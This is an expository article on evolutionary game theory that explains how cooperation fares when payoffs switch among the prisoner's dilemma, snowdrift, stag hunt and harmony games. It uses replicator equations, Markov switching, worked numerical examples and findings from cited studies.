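# Cooperation when the game itself changes: switching between the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt

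## What are the three games, and what does it mean for the game to change?

Evolutionary game theory uses mathematics to study how behaviours spread through a population when each one's success depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought game theory into biology in the 1970s by treating payoffs as reproductive success. A strategy is then an inherited trait that becomes common if its carriers leave more offspring. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe a second interpretation with the same mathematics, in which individuals copy others who are doing better.

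Cooperation has long been hard to explain. A cooperator gives something up to benefit somebody else, while a defector takes the benefit and gives up nothing, so selection should favour the defector. Most models of how cooperation survives assume one fixed table of payoffs, but real payoffs change. Seasons and markets alter the value of a helpful act, and so can the players' own actions, as when herders overgraze a common pasture and leave less for everyone the following year.

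### Four payoffs and two differences

Two players meet, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff") and the defector gets T (the "temptation"). In all the dilemmas below, R is larger than P, so a pair of cooperators does better than a pair of defectors.

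How much a player gains by defecting depends on what the partner does. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns T instead of R, a gain of T − R. If the partner defects, the gain is P − S. In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) call T − R greed and P − S fear, meaning only the differences in payoff, not states of mind. (One sentence of their paper swaps the two terms when describing the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, but the definitions are the usual ones.) The signs of greed and fear sort the games into four types.

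When both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with T > R > P > S. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can get a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and both get longer sentences than if they had kept silent.

The snowdrift game involves greed but not fear, and its payoffs rank T > R > S > P. Snow blocks a road, and one person is stuck at each end. Each would rather let the other shovel, but if the other won't, shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Biologists also know this ranking as the hawk-dove game.

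The stag hunt has R > T > P > S, so there is fear but no greed. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter has a reason to leave the stag for a hare only if they doubt that the partner will stay.

If neither greed nor fear is positive, cooperating gives the higher payoff against any partner. This is the harmony game, R > T and S > P, which *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) lists as by-product mutualism. It poses no dilemma, but it matters here because a population can switch into and out of it.

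A small change in payoffs can turn one game into another. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and the snowdrift game with R = 3, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 0. The only difference is that the values of S and P are swapped, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes the snowdrift game if the environment changes to make mutual defection slightly worse and lone cooperation slightly better.

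### What selection does in each game

Take a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator then earns xR + (1 − x)S on average, and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. The replicator equation states that a strategy's share grows in proportion to the gap between its own payoff and the population's average payoff. For cooperators that gap equals (1 − x) times their advantage over defectors, which gives

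dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)].

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when either type is missing, because without mutation a missing type cannot return. Otherwise, the sign of the square bracket determines whether the share of cooperators rises or falls. The bracket is a straight line in x that goes from S − P when cooperators are very rare to R − T when nearly everyone cooperates. Fear therefore determines whether a few cooperators can invade a population of defectors, and greed determines whether a few defectors can invade a population of cooperators.

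Where the line crosses zero between 0 and 1, there is an interior rest point at

x* = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P).

| Game | Greed, T − R | Fear, P − S | Outcome in a large mixed population | Interior point x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | positive | positive | Defectors take over | none |
| Snowdrift | positive | negative | Cooperators and defectors coexist | stable |
| Stag hunt | negative | positive | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start | unstable |
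| Harmony | negative | negative | Cooperators take over | none |

With the payoffs used by Roca and colleagues, the snowdrift mixture is one third cooperators. Their stag hunt has R = 6, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2, which puts the tipping point x* at one half. A population that starts with more cooperators than that goes to full cooperation, and one that starts with fewer goes to full defection. In a stag hunt, the strategy that takes over from the wider range of starting points is called "risk-dominant". Cooperation is risk-dominant when x* is below one half, or equivalently when R + S > T + P.

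Only the two differences appear in the equation. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) states this as a rule: adding a constant to any column of the payoff table does not change the dynamics. For example, a bonus for meeting a cooperator cancels out because cooperators and defectors both meet cooperators with probability x. The rule depends on this equal mixing, which Roca and colleagues list among the assumptions behind the replicator equation, along with an infinitely large population, no mutation, and growth that is linear in payoff. On a network, cooperators may have more cooperative neighbours than defectors do, in which case the bonus no longer cancels.

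### The payoff tables

The simplest prisoner's dilemma is the donation game. A cooperator loses c to give the partner b, with b > c > 0, and a defector does nothing. Greed and fear both equal c, so the replicator equation reduces to dx/dt = −cx(1 − x), which does not contain b. In a large mixed population, raising b from 2 to 20 for everyone therefore increases everyone's payoff but does not slow the loss of cooperators. The benefit b affects that loss only if cooperators meet each other more often than by chance, or if the size of b depends on what the partners have done.

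In the cost-sharing snowdrift game, clearing the blocked road is worth b to each person and costs c in total, which two shovellers split. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, contrast this game, in which both players receive the full benefit and only the cost is divided, with the donation game. The pair's total payoff is 2b − c whether one person shovels or both do, so the conflict is over who bears the cost. For b > c, the stable share of cooperators is 1 − c/(2b − c). If b falls below c but stays above c/2, a lone shoveller's payoff, S, becomes negative and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

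A third set of tables fixes R = 1 and P = 0 and varies a single number. *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009) represents all games with this scaling as points on a plane, with T on one axis and S on the other. The lines T = 1 and S = 0 divide the plane into four quadrants, one for each type of game. *An Evolutionary Game With the Game Transitions Based on the Markov Process* (Feng, Pi and colleagues, 2025) uses one line through each of three quadrants, so that an individual can move among all three dilemmas.

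| Table | R | S | T | P | Long-run share of cooperators, large mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 | 0 |
| Cost-sharing snowdrift (b > c) | b − c/2 | b − c | b | 0 | 1 − c/(2b − c) |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma (b > 1) | 1 | 0 | b | 0 | 0 |
| Snowdrift with parameter r | 1 | 1 − r | 1 + r | 0 | 1 − r |
| Stag hunt with parameter r | 1 | −r | r | 0 | 1 if the start is above r, 0 if below |

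In the weak prisoner's dilemma, b is the temptation payoff itself, not the benefit given to the partner. The game is called "weak" because P equals S. Fear is therefore zero, while greed is b − 1, so the game is exactly on the border with the snowdrift game. Its replicator equation is dx/dt = −(b − 1)x²(1 − x). Cooperators still disappear, but the last of them disappear slowly, because a defector gains only by meeting a cooperator and such meetings become rare.

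The parameter r lies between 0 and 1 in the other two tables. The snowdrift equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − r − x), and the stag hunt equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − r). With r = 0.3, the snowdrift population settles at 70 per cent cooperators, while the stag hunt population must start with more than 30 per cent cooperators to reach full cooperation. A larger r lowers the share of cooperators at which the snowdrift population settles and raises the starting share that the stag hunt population needs. Cooperators and defectors coexist in the settled snowdrift population, but everyone earns 1 − r², less than the payoff of 1 they would earn if all cooperated. The snowdrift table is the cost-sharing table divided by R, with r = c/(2b − c).

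Perc and Grigolini (2013), in *Collective behavior and evolutionary games*, say that moving to the weak prisoner's dilemma loses little generality. Kitts and colleagues dispute that for networks. They varied greed and fear separately in lattice simulations, with a thousand runs for each combination, and found that the two had strongly different effects on how much cooperation survived. The weak prisoner's dilemma has no fear, and in the donation game fear and greed can't vary separately, so a network result found with either of these one-parameter tables may not hold for prisoner's dilemmas in general.

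### A game that switches

A Markov chain moves among a set of states, which can be games, and the probability of each move depends only on the present state. Suppose two farmers share an irrigation channel. Clearing it takes labor worth c = 2 in total, and a clear channel is worth b = 3 to each of them in a good year and b = 1.5 in a poor one. The good-year game is a snowdrift game with a stable mixture of half cooperators and half defectors, and the poor-year game is a prisoner's dilemma. A poor year follows a good one with probability 0.1, and a good year follows a poor one with probability 0.3.

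The long-run share of time that the chain spends in each state is its stationary distribution. We can find it by setting the flow out of each state equal to the flow in. If g is the share of good years, then 0.1g = 0.3(1 − g), so g = 0.75. In general, if the chain leaves game 1 with probability p and game 2 with probability q, it spends q/(p + q) of the time in game 1. The starting point soon stops mattering. After a good year, the chance of a good year is 0.90 one year later, 0.84 two years later and 0.804 three years later. The gap between this chance and 0.75 is multiplied by 1 − p − q = 0.6 each year. Feng and colleagues derive the corresponding continuous-time formula for any number of games arranged in a line, with switching rates replacing yearly probabilities.

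The stationary distribution doesn't show how long each run of good or bad years lasts. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.03, good years still make up three quarters of the total, but an average run of them lasts 100 years instead of 10. The averaged game, a single payoff table that weights each game by its share of time, is the same in both cases. Whether the outcome for the population is also the same depends on how fast strategies spread compared with how fast the games switch.

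### Chance, selection and copying

The number of cooperators in a finite population is a Markov chain too. Without mutation, it eventually reaches zero or the full population size N and stays there. This happens even in the snowdrift game, although Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time it takes grows exponentially with N when the replicator equation predicts coexistence. Researchers therefore usually calculate the fixation probability, which is the chance that the descendants or imitators of a single mutant take over the whole population. If strategy doesn't affect success, each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the one whose descendants or imitators take over, so the fixation probability is 1/N.

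For processes in which the number of cooperators changes by at most one at a time, the calculation is exact in a mixed population. Let γ₁ be the chance of losing a cooperator divided by the chance of gaining one when there is one cooperator present, γ₂ the same ratio when there are two, and so on. The fixation probability of a single cooperator is then

ρ_C = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_{N−1}).

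Two tests of success are common. Selection favours the spread of cooperation if ρ_C exceeds 1/N, and it favours cooperation over defection if ρ_C exceeds ρ_D, the fixation probability of a single defector among cooperators. The ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is the product of all the γ's. A game can pass one test and fail the other, so it matters which one a paper uses.

Most exact results assume weak selection, the limit in which payoffs change reproductive success only slightly. A typical formula sets fitness at 1 − δ + δ × payoff, with δ close to zero. The biological justification is that a single game is only one of many influences on an individual's success. The assumption also simplifies the mathematics. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that weak selection tends to make the functions involved linear, so the conditions for cooperation become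 simple inequalities in the payoffs. Those inequalities may not hold when payoffs strongly affect reproductive success.

A model also needs a rule for who replaces or copies whom. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. The rule has a social version as well, in which a random individual decides to reconsider and picks a neighbour to imitate, with fitter neighbours more likely to serve as models. Under pairwise comparison, an individual i looks at one neighbour j and copies it with probability

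1/(1 + exp[−δ(π_j − π_i)]),

where π_i and π_j are their payoffs. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) analysed this rule in finite populations at every strength of selection. With δ = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and with δ very large the individual almost always copies the better earner and never the worse.

Under pairwise comparison in a large mixed population, a chosen individual is a defector and its model a cooperator with probability x(1 − x), and the reverse is equally likely. Subtracting the switches to defection from the switches to cooperation gives a net change of x(1 − x) tanh[(δ/2)(π_C − π_D)], where π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. For small δ, this reduces to the replicator equation multiplied by δ/2. For large δ, the population changes at a different speed but in the same direction, so the four outcomes in the first table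 still hold as long as the game is fixed.

### What drives the change, and who shares it

*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) gives a notation that makes the main distinction precise. Two partners are playing game i, and s of them cooperate, where s is 0, 1 or 2. They play game j next with a probability that may depend on i, j and s. The switching is endogenous if that probability depends on s, and exogenous if it doesn't, as when outside forces such as weather or markets drive it. The irrigation example was exogenous, since poor years came regardless of who had cleared the channel. If neglect made poor years more likely, the switching would be endogenous, and the share of time spent in each game would depend on how many farmers cooperated.

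Models also differ in whether the changing environment belongs to the whole population, to an individual or its neighbourhood, or to a single link between two individuals. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026) sort earlier work this way in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*.

Seasons are the clearest example of exogenous switching for a whole population. Szolnoki and Perc (2019), in *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, alternate between two pairs of values for T and S at regular intervals, for every player at once. The overgrazed pasture is the endogenous counterpart, because the herders' own grazing determines how much grass is left for all of them. In *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025), the payoffs depend directly on the population's current level of cooperation.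 Feedback can also change which type of game a population plays. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, start from all four games and find critical levels of temptation and punishment at which one type changes into another.

When the game changes separately for each individual, two partners can face different payoff tables in the same encounter, one playing a stag hunt and the other a snowdrift game. Feng and colleagues intend this to represent changing psychology. Each person switches games at random times, regardless of what anyone does, and receives payoffs from their own current table. In the endogenous version, each individual's surroundings depend on local behaviour. For example, the substances a microbe secretes change the chemistry around it, and so the benefits available there.

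The game can change separately for each linked pair of players. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026) let the game on each link last for a random time and then change, independently of what the partners do. Their motivating example is the corn trade, where buyers have more bargaining power after the summer harvest and sellers have more in winter. The example fits the model only loosely, because a harvest affects the whole market at once, whereas the model lets one pair's game change while a neighboring pair's stays the same. A contract between one buyer and one seller, with terms that lapse at unpredictable dates, would fit better.

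Su and colleagues model endogenous change in pairs. If both partners cooperate, they next play a donation game with a large benefit, and if either defects, they play one with a smaller benefit. Each game alone is a prisoner's dilemma, but the rule for switching between them can change the incentives so much that selection acts as though the partners were playing a different, fixed game, called the effective game. Feedback can also work against cooperators. In the model of Betz and colleagues, each link is either rich or depleted, and cooperation tends to make it rich. A rich link is a prisoner's dilemma, where defection gives the higher payoff, and a depleted link is a harmony game, where cooperation does.

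## What happens when outside forces switch the game in a large mixed population?

When weather or a market sets the game, nothing the players do alters the schedule. It only remains to work out how a given sequence of games moves the share of cooperators, x. The log-odds of cooperation, L = ln[x/(1 − x)], is easier to follow than x itself. It is zero when half the population cooperates, about 4.6 at 99 per cent and about −4.6 at 1 per cent. Dividing the replicator equation by x(1 − x) gives its rate of change:

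dL/dt = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P).

Each game therefore changes L at a rate equal to the cooperators' current payoff advantage over defectors, and the total change over a sequence of games is the sum of the changes during each one.

### Switching among prisoner's dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T and S − P are both negative, so L falls whatever x is. Suppose that every game in a sequence is a prisoner's dilemma, and let m be the smallest value of greed or fear in any of them. Then L always falls at a rate of at least m. If x₀ is the starting share of cooperators, then after a time t

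x/(1 − x) ≤ [x₀/(1 − x₀)] e^(−mt).

No switching schedule can sustain cooperation here, whether it is regular or random, fast or slow. In the donation game, L falls at exactly c per unit of time. With c = 1, the share of cooperators drops from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about 9.2 units of time, whether b stays fixed or changes every season.

In the weak prisoner's dilemma m is zero, so this bound doesn't help. The share of cooperators still goes to zero, but it eventually shrinks like 1/[(b − 1)t] instead of exponentially.

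The argument assumes that the game switches for everyone at once. Cooperators and defectors then face the same payoff table and meet the same mix of partners, so defectors always earn more. If some pairs played a game with higher payoffs than others, and cooperators were more often in those pairs, the average cooperator could earn more than the average defector even if every game were a prisoner's dilemma.

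With a shared switch, cooperation can last only if at least one game in the sequence is not a prisoner's dilemma. In *On evolutionary games with periodic payoffs* (2013), a periodic term cuts the payoff for defection in a prisoner's dilemma. As in a stag hunt, the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. They take over if they start at more than 60 per cent of the population, and defectors take over otherwise. The log-odds argument implies that the cut must take the game out of the prisoner's dilemma for part of each cycle.

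### Fast switching and the averaged game

If the games switch so often that L hardly changes during any one of them, x stays nearly constant over many switches. L then changes at the average of the games' rates, weighted by the share of time each game is played. Since each rate is linear in the payoffs, this average equals the cooperators' advantage in a game whose payoffs are averaged with the same weights, and the population behaves as though it always played that game.

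In the irrigation example, a clear channel is worth 2.625 to each farmer on average, and clearing it costs 2. If farmers change their habits slowly over many years, the share who cooperate settles at 1 − 2/3.25, or about 38 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if every year were good and zero if every year were poor.

A chain of three games works the same way. Feng and colleagues simulated individuals who each move back and forth along a line from the weak prisoner's dilemma (PD) through the snowdrift game (SD) to the stag hunt (SH). In one of their settings, the forward rates are 0.02 (PD to SD) and 0.06 (SD to SH), and the backward rates are 0.04 (SD to PD) and 0.08 (SH to SD). If a single chain with these rates governs a whole mixed population, the long-run flow from each game to the next must equal the flow back. If w is the share of time spent in each game, then 0.02 × w(PD) = 0.04 × w(SD),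 so the snowdrift game gets half as much time as the prisoner's dilemma. Likewise, 0.06 × w(SD) = 0.08 × w(SH), so the stag hunt gets three quarters as much time as the snowdrift game. The shares are 8/15 for PD, 4/15 for SD and 3/15 for SH. With b = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the average of the tables, weighted by these shares, is as follows.

| Game | Share of time | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
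| Weak prisoner's dilemma | 8/15 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Snowdrift | 4/15 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3/15 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Averaged game | | 1 | 1/30 | 1.3 | 0 |

The averaged game is barely a snowdrift game, with a greed of 3/10 and a fear of −1/30. The stable share of cooperators is therefore (1/30)/(1/30 + 3/10), or 10 per cent.

Cooperators survive here because S is greater than P in the averaged game. The weak prisoner's dilemma doesn't affect that difference, since its own S and P are equal. S is therefore greater than P when the snowdrift game's contribution, 4(1 − r), exceeds the stag hunt's, 3r, which happens when r is below 4/7. A larger temptation b lowers the final share of cooperators but can't reduce it to zero. With r = 0.6, however, the averaged game is a prisoner's dilemma and cooperators disappear.

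The figure of 10 per cent is based on faster switching than occurs at these rates. At the original rates, each visit to the snowdrift game lasts 10 units of time on average. L can rise by up to 0.5 per unit in that game, so cooperators can grow from 1 per cent to nearly half the population in a single visit. Multiplying all four rates by 100 would leave the shares of time unchanged and make the averaged game a good approximation.

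Even so, the averaged game correctly predicts, at any switching speed, that neither type dies out in an infinite population. When cooperators are very rare, each game changes L at the constant rate S − P, so their long-run growth rate is the average of S − P, here 1/30, however long each game lasts. Rare defectors likewise grow at the average of T − R, which is 0.3. With slow switching, though, the share of cooperators swings widely and spends long periods near zero, and in a finite population such a swing can eliminate the last cooperator. *Persistence and extinction for stochastic ecological models with internal and external variables* (2018) gives general theorems on coexistence and extinction in randomly changing environments and applies them to games, including a hawk-dove game whose payoffs vary by 40 per cent around their means.

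### Slow switching and the order of the games

If each game lasts long enough for the population to settle, the next game starts with the share of cooperators that the last one left. Suppose that rare mutations always keep a few cooperators and a few defectors in the population. The prisoner's dilemma leaves almost no cooperators. If the snowdrift game comes next, their share rises to 1 − r. The stag hunt needs a starting share above r to reach full cooperation, so going from the prisoner's dilemma to the snowdrift game to the stag hunt ends in full cooperation if 1 − r is larger than r, which means r is below one half. If the stag hunt directly follows the prisoner's dilemma, the share starts far below r and the population stays at defection.

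In the three-game chain, the games lie in a line, so the stag hunt always follows the snowdrift game. Full cooperation lasts only until the chain moves back to the snowdrift game, which returns the share of cooperators to 1 − r. The prisoner's dilemma then drives it close to zero. For r below one half, the long-run average share of cooperators under very slow switching is therefore (4/15)(1 − r) + 3/15. With b = 1.5, this average compares with fast switching as follows:

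| r | Cooperators, very fast switching | Average share of cooperators, very slow switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 11% |

Whether fast or slow switching is better for cooperation depends on r. When r is small, fast switching is better because the snowdrift game and the stag hunt offset the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Under slow switching, the prisoner's dilemma lasts long enough to eliminate nearly all the cooperators. When r is larger, slow switching is better because cooperators have longer to recover. At r = 0.6, cooperators reach only 40 per cent in the snowdrift game, which is too few for cooperation to spread in the stag hunt, so the 11 per cent comes entirely from the snowdrift periods.

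Szolnoki and Perc simulated players on square lattices and random networks, and also found that the games determine whether fast or slow alternation gives more cooperation. They alternated a harmony game (T = 0.9, S = 0.1) with another game for equal lengths of time, with R = 1 and P = 0 in both. Slow alternation gave more cooperation when the other game was a snowdrift game. The same is true in a mixed population. If the snowdrift game has T = 2 and S = 0.5, fast alternation acts like the averaged game and settles at 40 per cent cooperators, while very slow alternation moves the population between full cooperation and one third cooperators, which averages 67 per cent.

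When the other game is a stag hunt, longer periods affect the lattice and the mixed population differently. Szolnoki and Perc used T = 0.92 and S = −0.5, which put the tipping point in a mixed population at 86 per cent cooperators. Once a long harmony period has taken a mixed population past that point, the stag hunt keeps it at full cooperation. On the lattice, longer periods reduced cooperation because clusters of defectors expanded faster during the stag hunt than clusters of cooperators did during the harmony game.

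Szolnoki and Perc found that switching gave a simple average of the two games' cooperation levels only when both were snowdrift games. On the lattice, 57 per cent of players cooperated when r was always 0.3, and 8 per cent when it was always 0.7. Switching between the two games gave roughly the midpoint at almost every speed. In a mixed population, the same games give 70 and 30 per cent cooperators. Their averaged game, with r = 0.5, gives 50 per cent, so very fast and very slow switching also lead to the same average there.

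### Routes out of the prisoner's dilemma

The order of games matters when trying to move a population out of defection. *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Helbing and Lozano, 2009) describes six routes, each a sequence of games that begins with the prisoner's dilemma. The paper tracks whether greed and fear are positive or negative, and adds small random fluctuations so that a population can leave full defection.

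| Route | Sequence of games | What happens to a population of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma, harmony | Moves to full cooperation |
| 2 | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt | Stays at defection unless a fluctuation carries it past the tipping point |
| 3 | Prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift | Rises gradually to a mixture |
| 4 | Prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, harmony | Rises gradually to full cooperation |
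| 5 | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, harmony | Moves to full cooperation in the harmony game at the latest |
| 6 | Prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, harmony, stag hunt | Rises to full cooperation and stays there |

Routes 2 and 6 both end in the stag hunt but can have opposite outcomes, because the population enters it as defectors on route 2 and as cooperators on route 6. A path that skips route 6's harmony game and goes straight from the snowdrift game to the stag hunt leads to cooperation only if the share of cooperators in the snowdrift mixture is above the stag hunt's tipping point.

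Helbing and Lozano suggest that taxes could move a population along these routes. A tax on mutual defection lowers P and reduces fear, while a tax on defecting against a cooperator lowers T and reduces greed. Route 6 needs taxes that change over time. In its last step, once everyone cooperates, the government can remove the measures against fear and cooperation will last as long as greed stays negative, because a few defectors among cooperators then earn less than their neighbours. Route 2 never goes through the snowdrift game, but a government can still make success on it more likely by making greed strongly negative. With a fear of 1, lowering greed from −1 to −9 lowers the tipping point from 50 to 10 per cent.

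The same map also covers familiar explanations of cooperation, which Helbing and Lozano treat as changes to the payoffs of the donation game. When relatives play each other, greed and fear both fall from c to c − br, where r is the players' relatedness. Both change sign together, so the game goes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game. When partners meet repeatedly and reciprocate, fear stays at c while greed falls, which produces a stag hunt. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 90 per cent chance of another round, reciprocators spread once they exceed about 6 per cent of the population.

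*Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) describes a model that follows route 4 without any policy. Pairs of predators hunt a herd, and each predator either stalks (the safer choice) or chases. Chasing is the cooperative act, because it also makes the partner's hunt more likely to succeed. Body size m evolves much more slowly than behaviour, so the game changes slowly while behaviour adapts to it. In the paper's numerical example, a predator's appetite is m and the prey it can catch weighs m³. Between m = 0.58 and m = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and all predators stalk. Above m = 1, a catch leaves some meat for an unsuccessful partner, and the game becomes a hawk-dove game. From m = 1.41 upward, one carcass is enough to feed two predators, and all predators chase.

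Behaviour changes gradually along this path because the stable mixture in the hawk-dove game shifts smoothly with m. Király and colleagues point out that a population leaving a stag hunt would instead jump from one pure behaviour to the other. In their example, predators that start below m = 0.58 evolve to become smaller and never reach the prisoner's dilemma. They chose the numbers to illustrate the method, not to describe real lions.

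### When growth multiplies

The averaged game uses the ordinary mean of each payoff, which can be misleading when payoffs determine how much a type multiplies from one generation to the next. Stollmeier and Nagler (2018), in *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs*, start with two populations whose growth factors both average 1.05. One grows by factors of 1 and 1.1 in alternate generations and is 10 per cent larger after two generations. The other alternates between factors of 0.6 and 1.5 and is 10 per cent smaller, since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of the factors or, equivalently, the mean of their logarithms.

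Stollmeier and Nagler therefore use a replicator equation with separate generations, in which each type's share is multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. All payoffs must be positive. The odds x/(1 − x) are then multiplied by π_C/π_D in each generation, where π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, so L changes by

ln π_C − ln π_D.

In one example, T = 2, R = 1.5 and S = 1, and P is 0.1 or 2.1 with equal chance in each generation. The mean of P is 1.1, so the averaged game is a prisoner's dilemma with T > R > P > S. But a rare cooperator meets almost only defectors and earns 1 in every generation, while the defectors earn 0.1 or 2.1. The mean of ln P is −0.78 and ln S is 0, so L rises by 0.78 per generation on average and rare cooperators invade. Rare defectors also invade, because ln 2 is greater than ln 1.5. The two types therefore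 coexist, as in a snowdrift game.

If the two values of P strictly alternate, the share of cooperators ends up moving between about 31 and 43 per cent. Over the cycle, defectors earn 1.37 on average and cooperators 1.18, but defectors don't take over because the two types' payoffs have the same geometric mean. Stollmeier and Nagler call this coexistence "unfair". They expect it to be vulnerable to new mutants, since a type that could hedge against the fluctuations would do better than either.

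The example is consistent with the rule about sequences of prisoner's dilemmas because neither of its games is a prisoner's dilemma. With P = 0.1, the game is a snowdrift game. With P = 2.1, defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, but mutual defection also gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, so there is no dilemma. If both games had been prisoner's dilemmas, π_D would have exceeded π_C and L would have fallen in every generation.

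The result also depends on how large the fluctuations are compared with total payoffs. For small fluctuations, the geometric mean falls below the ordinary mean by roughly the variance divided by twice the mean. If individuals also earn a constant background payoff B from the rest of their lives, rare cooperators in the example invade only if (B + 0.1)(B + 2.1) is less than (B + 1)², which means B must be below 3.95. Adding the same constant to every payoff can therefore decide whether cooperation survives here, although it makes no difference in the continuous replicator equation.

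The prisoner's dilemma in Stollmeier and Nagler's paper has R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and a background payoff of 10, and P alternates between 2 + σ and 2 − σ. Under the geometric-mean rule, rare cooperators invade only when σ exceeds about 4.8, so P must swing very widely, from below −2.8 to above 6.8.

Fluctuations can also change the outcome of a game that already allows coexistence. In a hawk-dove game, two doves share a resource worth V, a hawk takes it all from a dove, and two hawks fight at a cost C to the loser. With constant V = 1 and C = 1.5, the population settles at two thirds hawks. When Stollmeier and Nagler let V or C fluctuate around these averages, doves became the majority because the fluctuations affected hawks' payoffs more. In another hawk-dove game, growing fluctuations hurt cooperators: the population first gained a second stable outcome, then lost coexistence and behaved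 like a prisoner's dilemma.

These effects are strongest when the environment changes about once per generation. If payoffs change many times within a lifetime, an individual's payoffs add up before it reproduces, so the ordinary mean applies again. If payoffs change very slowly, the population settles into each game in turn.

### Which rule for spreading strategies?

Stollmeier and Nagler use an equation that updates the entire population at once. They also tested a Moran process, in which one individual at a time reproduces and replaces another, and found similar effects in large finite populations. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, criticise earlier work for adding noise to the discrete replicator equation without modelling individuals, because that equation can produce behaviour, including chaos, that the classical replicator equation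 does not. They instead derive the effect from individual births and deaths.

In their model, everyone shares the same random payoff shock, with a mean of zero and a new value at each step. An individual's fitness is exp(s × payoff), where s is the strength of selection. A parent, selected with a probability proportional to fitness, then replaces a random individual. For a large population with weak selection, Wang and colleagues obtain

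dx/dt = s x(1 − x)[π_C − π_D + (½ − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²].

Here π_C and π_D are the average payoffs without noise, and σ_C and σ_D measure how strongly the shock affects each type, scaled by √s. The added term favours whichever type is in the minority. For example, suppose 10 per cent of the population are cooperators, and a shock makes their fitness relative to defectors e times larger or e times smaller (e ≈ 2.72). The chance that the next parent is a cooperator becomes 23 per cent or 4 per cent. The average is 13.6 per cent, above the original 10, because the chance for a rare type rises more after a good shock than it falls after a bad one. If a shock changes all four payoffs equally, σ_C equals σ_D and the effect disappears.

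Wang and colleagues' main example has R = 1, S = −1, T = 8 and P = 0, with noise proportional to each payoff and scaled by a factor k. For k below 1.22, the equation predicts that defectors always take over. Between 1.22 and 1.41, the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. Above 1.41, the two types coexist from any starting mix, with at least a third of the population cooperating. Simulations of 10,000 individuals with s = 0.1 gave the same sequence of outcomes. The noise needed is again large. With s = 0.1, k = 1.41 means each payoff has a standard deviation about 4.5 times the size of its mean. Stronger selection reduces the noise needed, and they estimate that noise about as large as the mean payoffs can then be enough.

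The effect of shared noise depends on the rule for updating strategies. Wang and colleagues found that it leaves the dynamics unchanged under pairwise comparison. The tanh formula for that rule treats gains and losses symmetrically, so equal upward and downward shocks can't reverse the direction of change, whichever type is rare. Under death-birth updating, noise has the same effect as in their main model.

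For other ways of turning payoff into fitness, Wang and colleagues separate two effects. The birth-death process itself favours the type with less variable payoffs. The curve that relates payoff to fitness can also favour variable payoffs if it bends upward, or steady ones if it bends downward. So cooperators may benefit if defectors' payoffs vary more. *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model* (2023) finds that this can happen in a population split into many small groups. The paper argues that defectors' payoffs are likely to vary more because others may punish them or withhold rewards, but that is an empirical claim the model can't test.

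In Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, the outcome depends on the process by which strategies spread even in an infinite population. They compare three processes that all give the replicator equation when payoffs are steady:

- If types grow as biological populations do, variance counts against them. A strategy that is best on average can die out if its payoffs vary much more than its rival's.
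- If players learn from each strategy's accumulated payoffs, the shocks average out, and a strategy that always does worse on average disappears however strong the noise is.
- If players imitate others on the basis of current payoffs, strong shocks can allow the worse strategy to survive.

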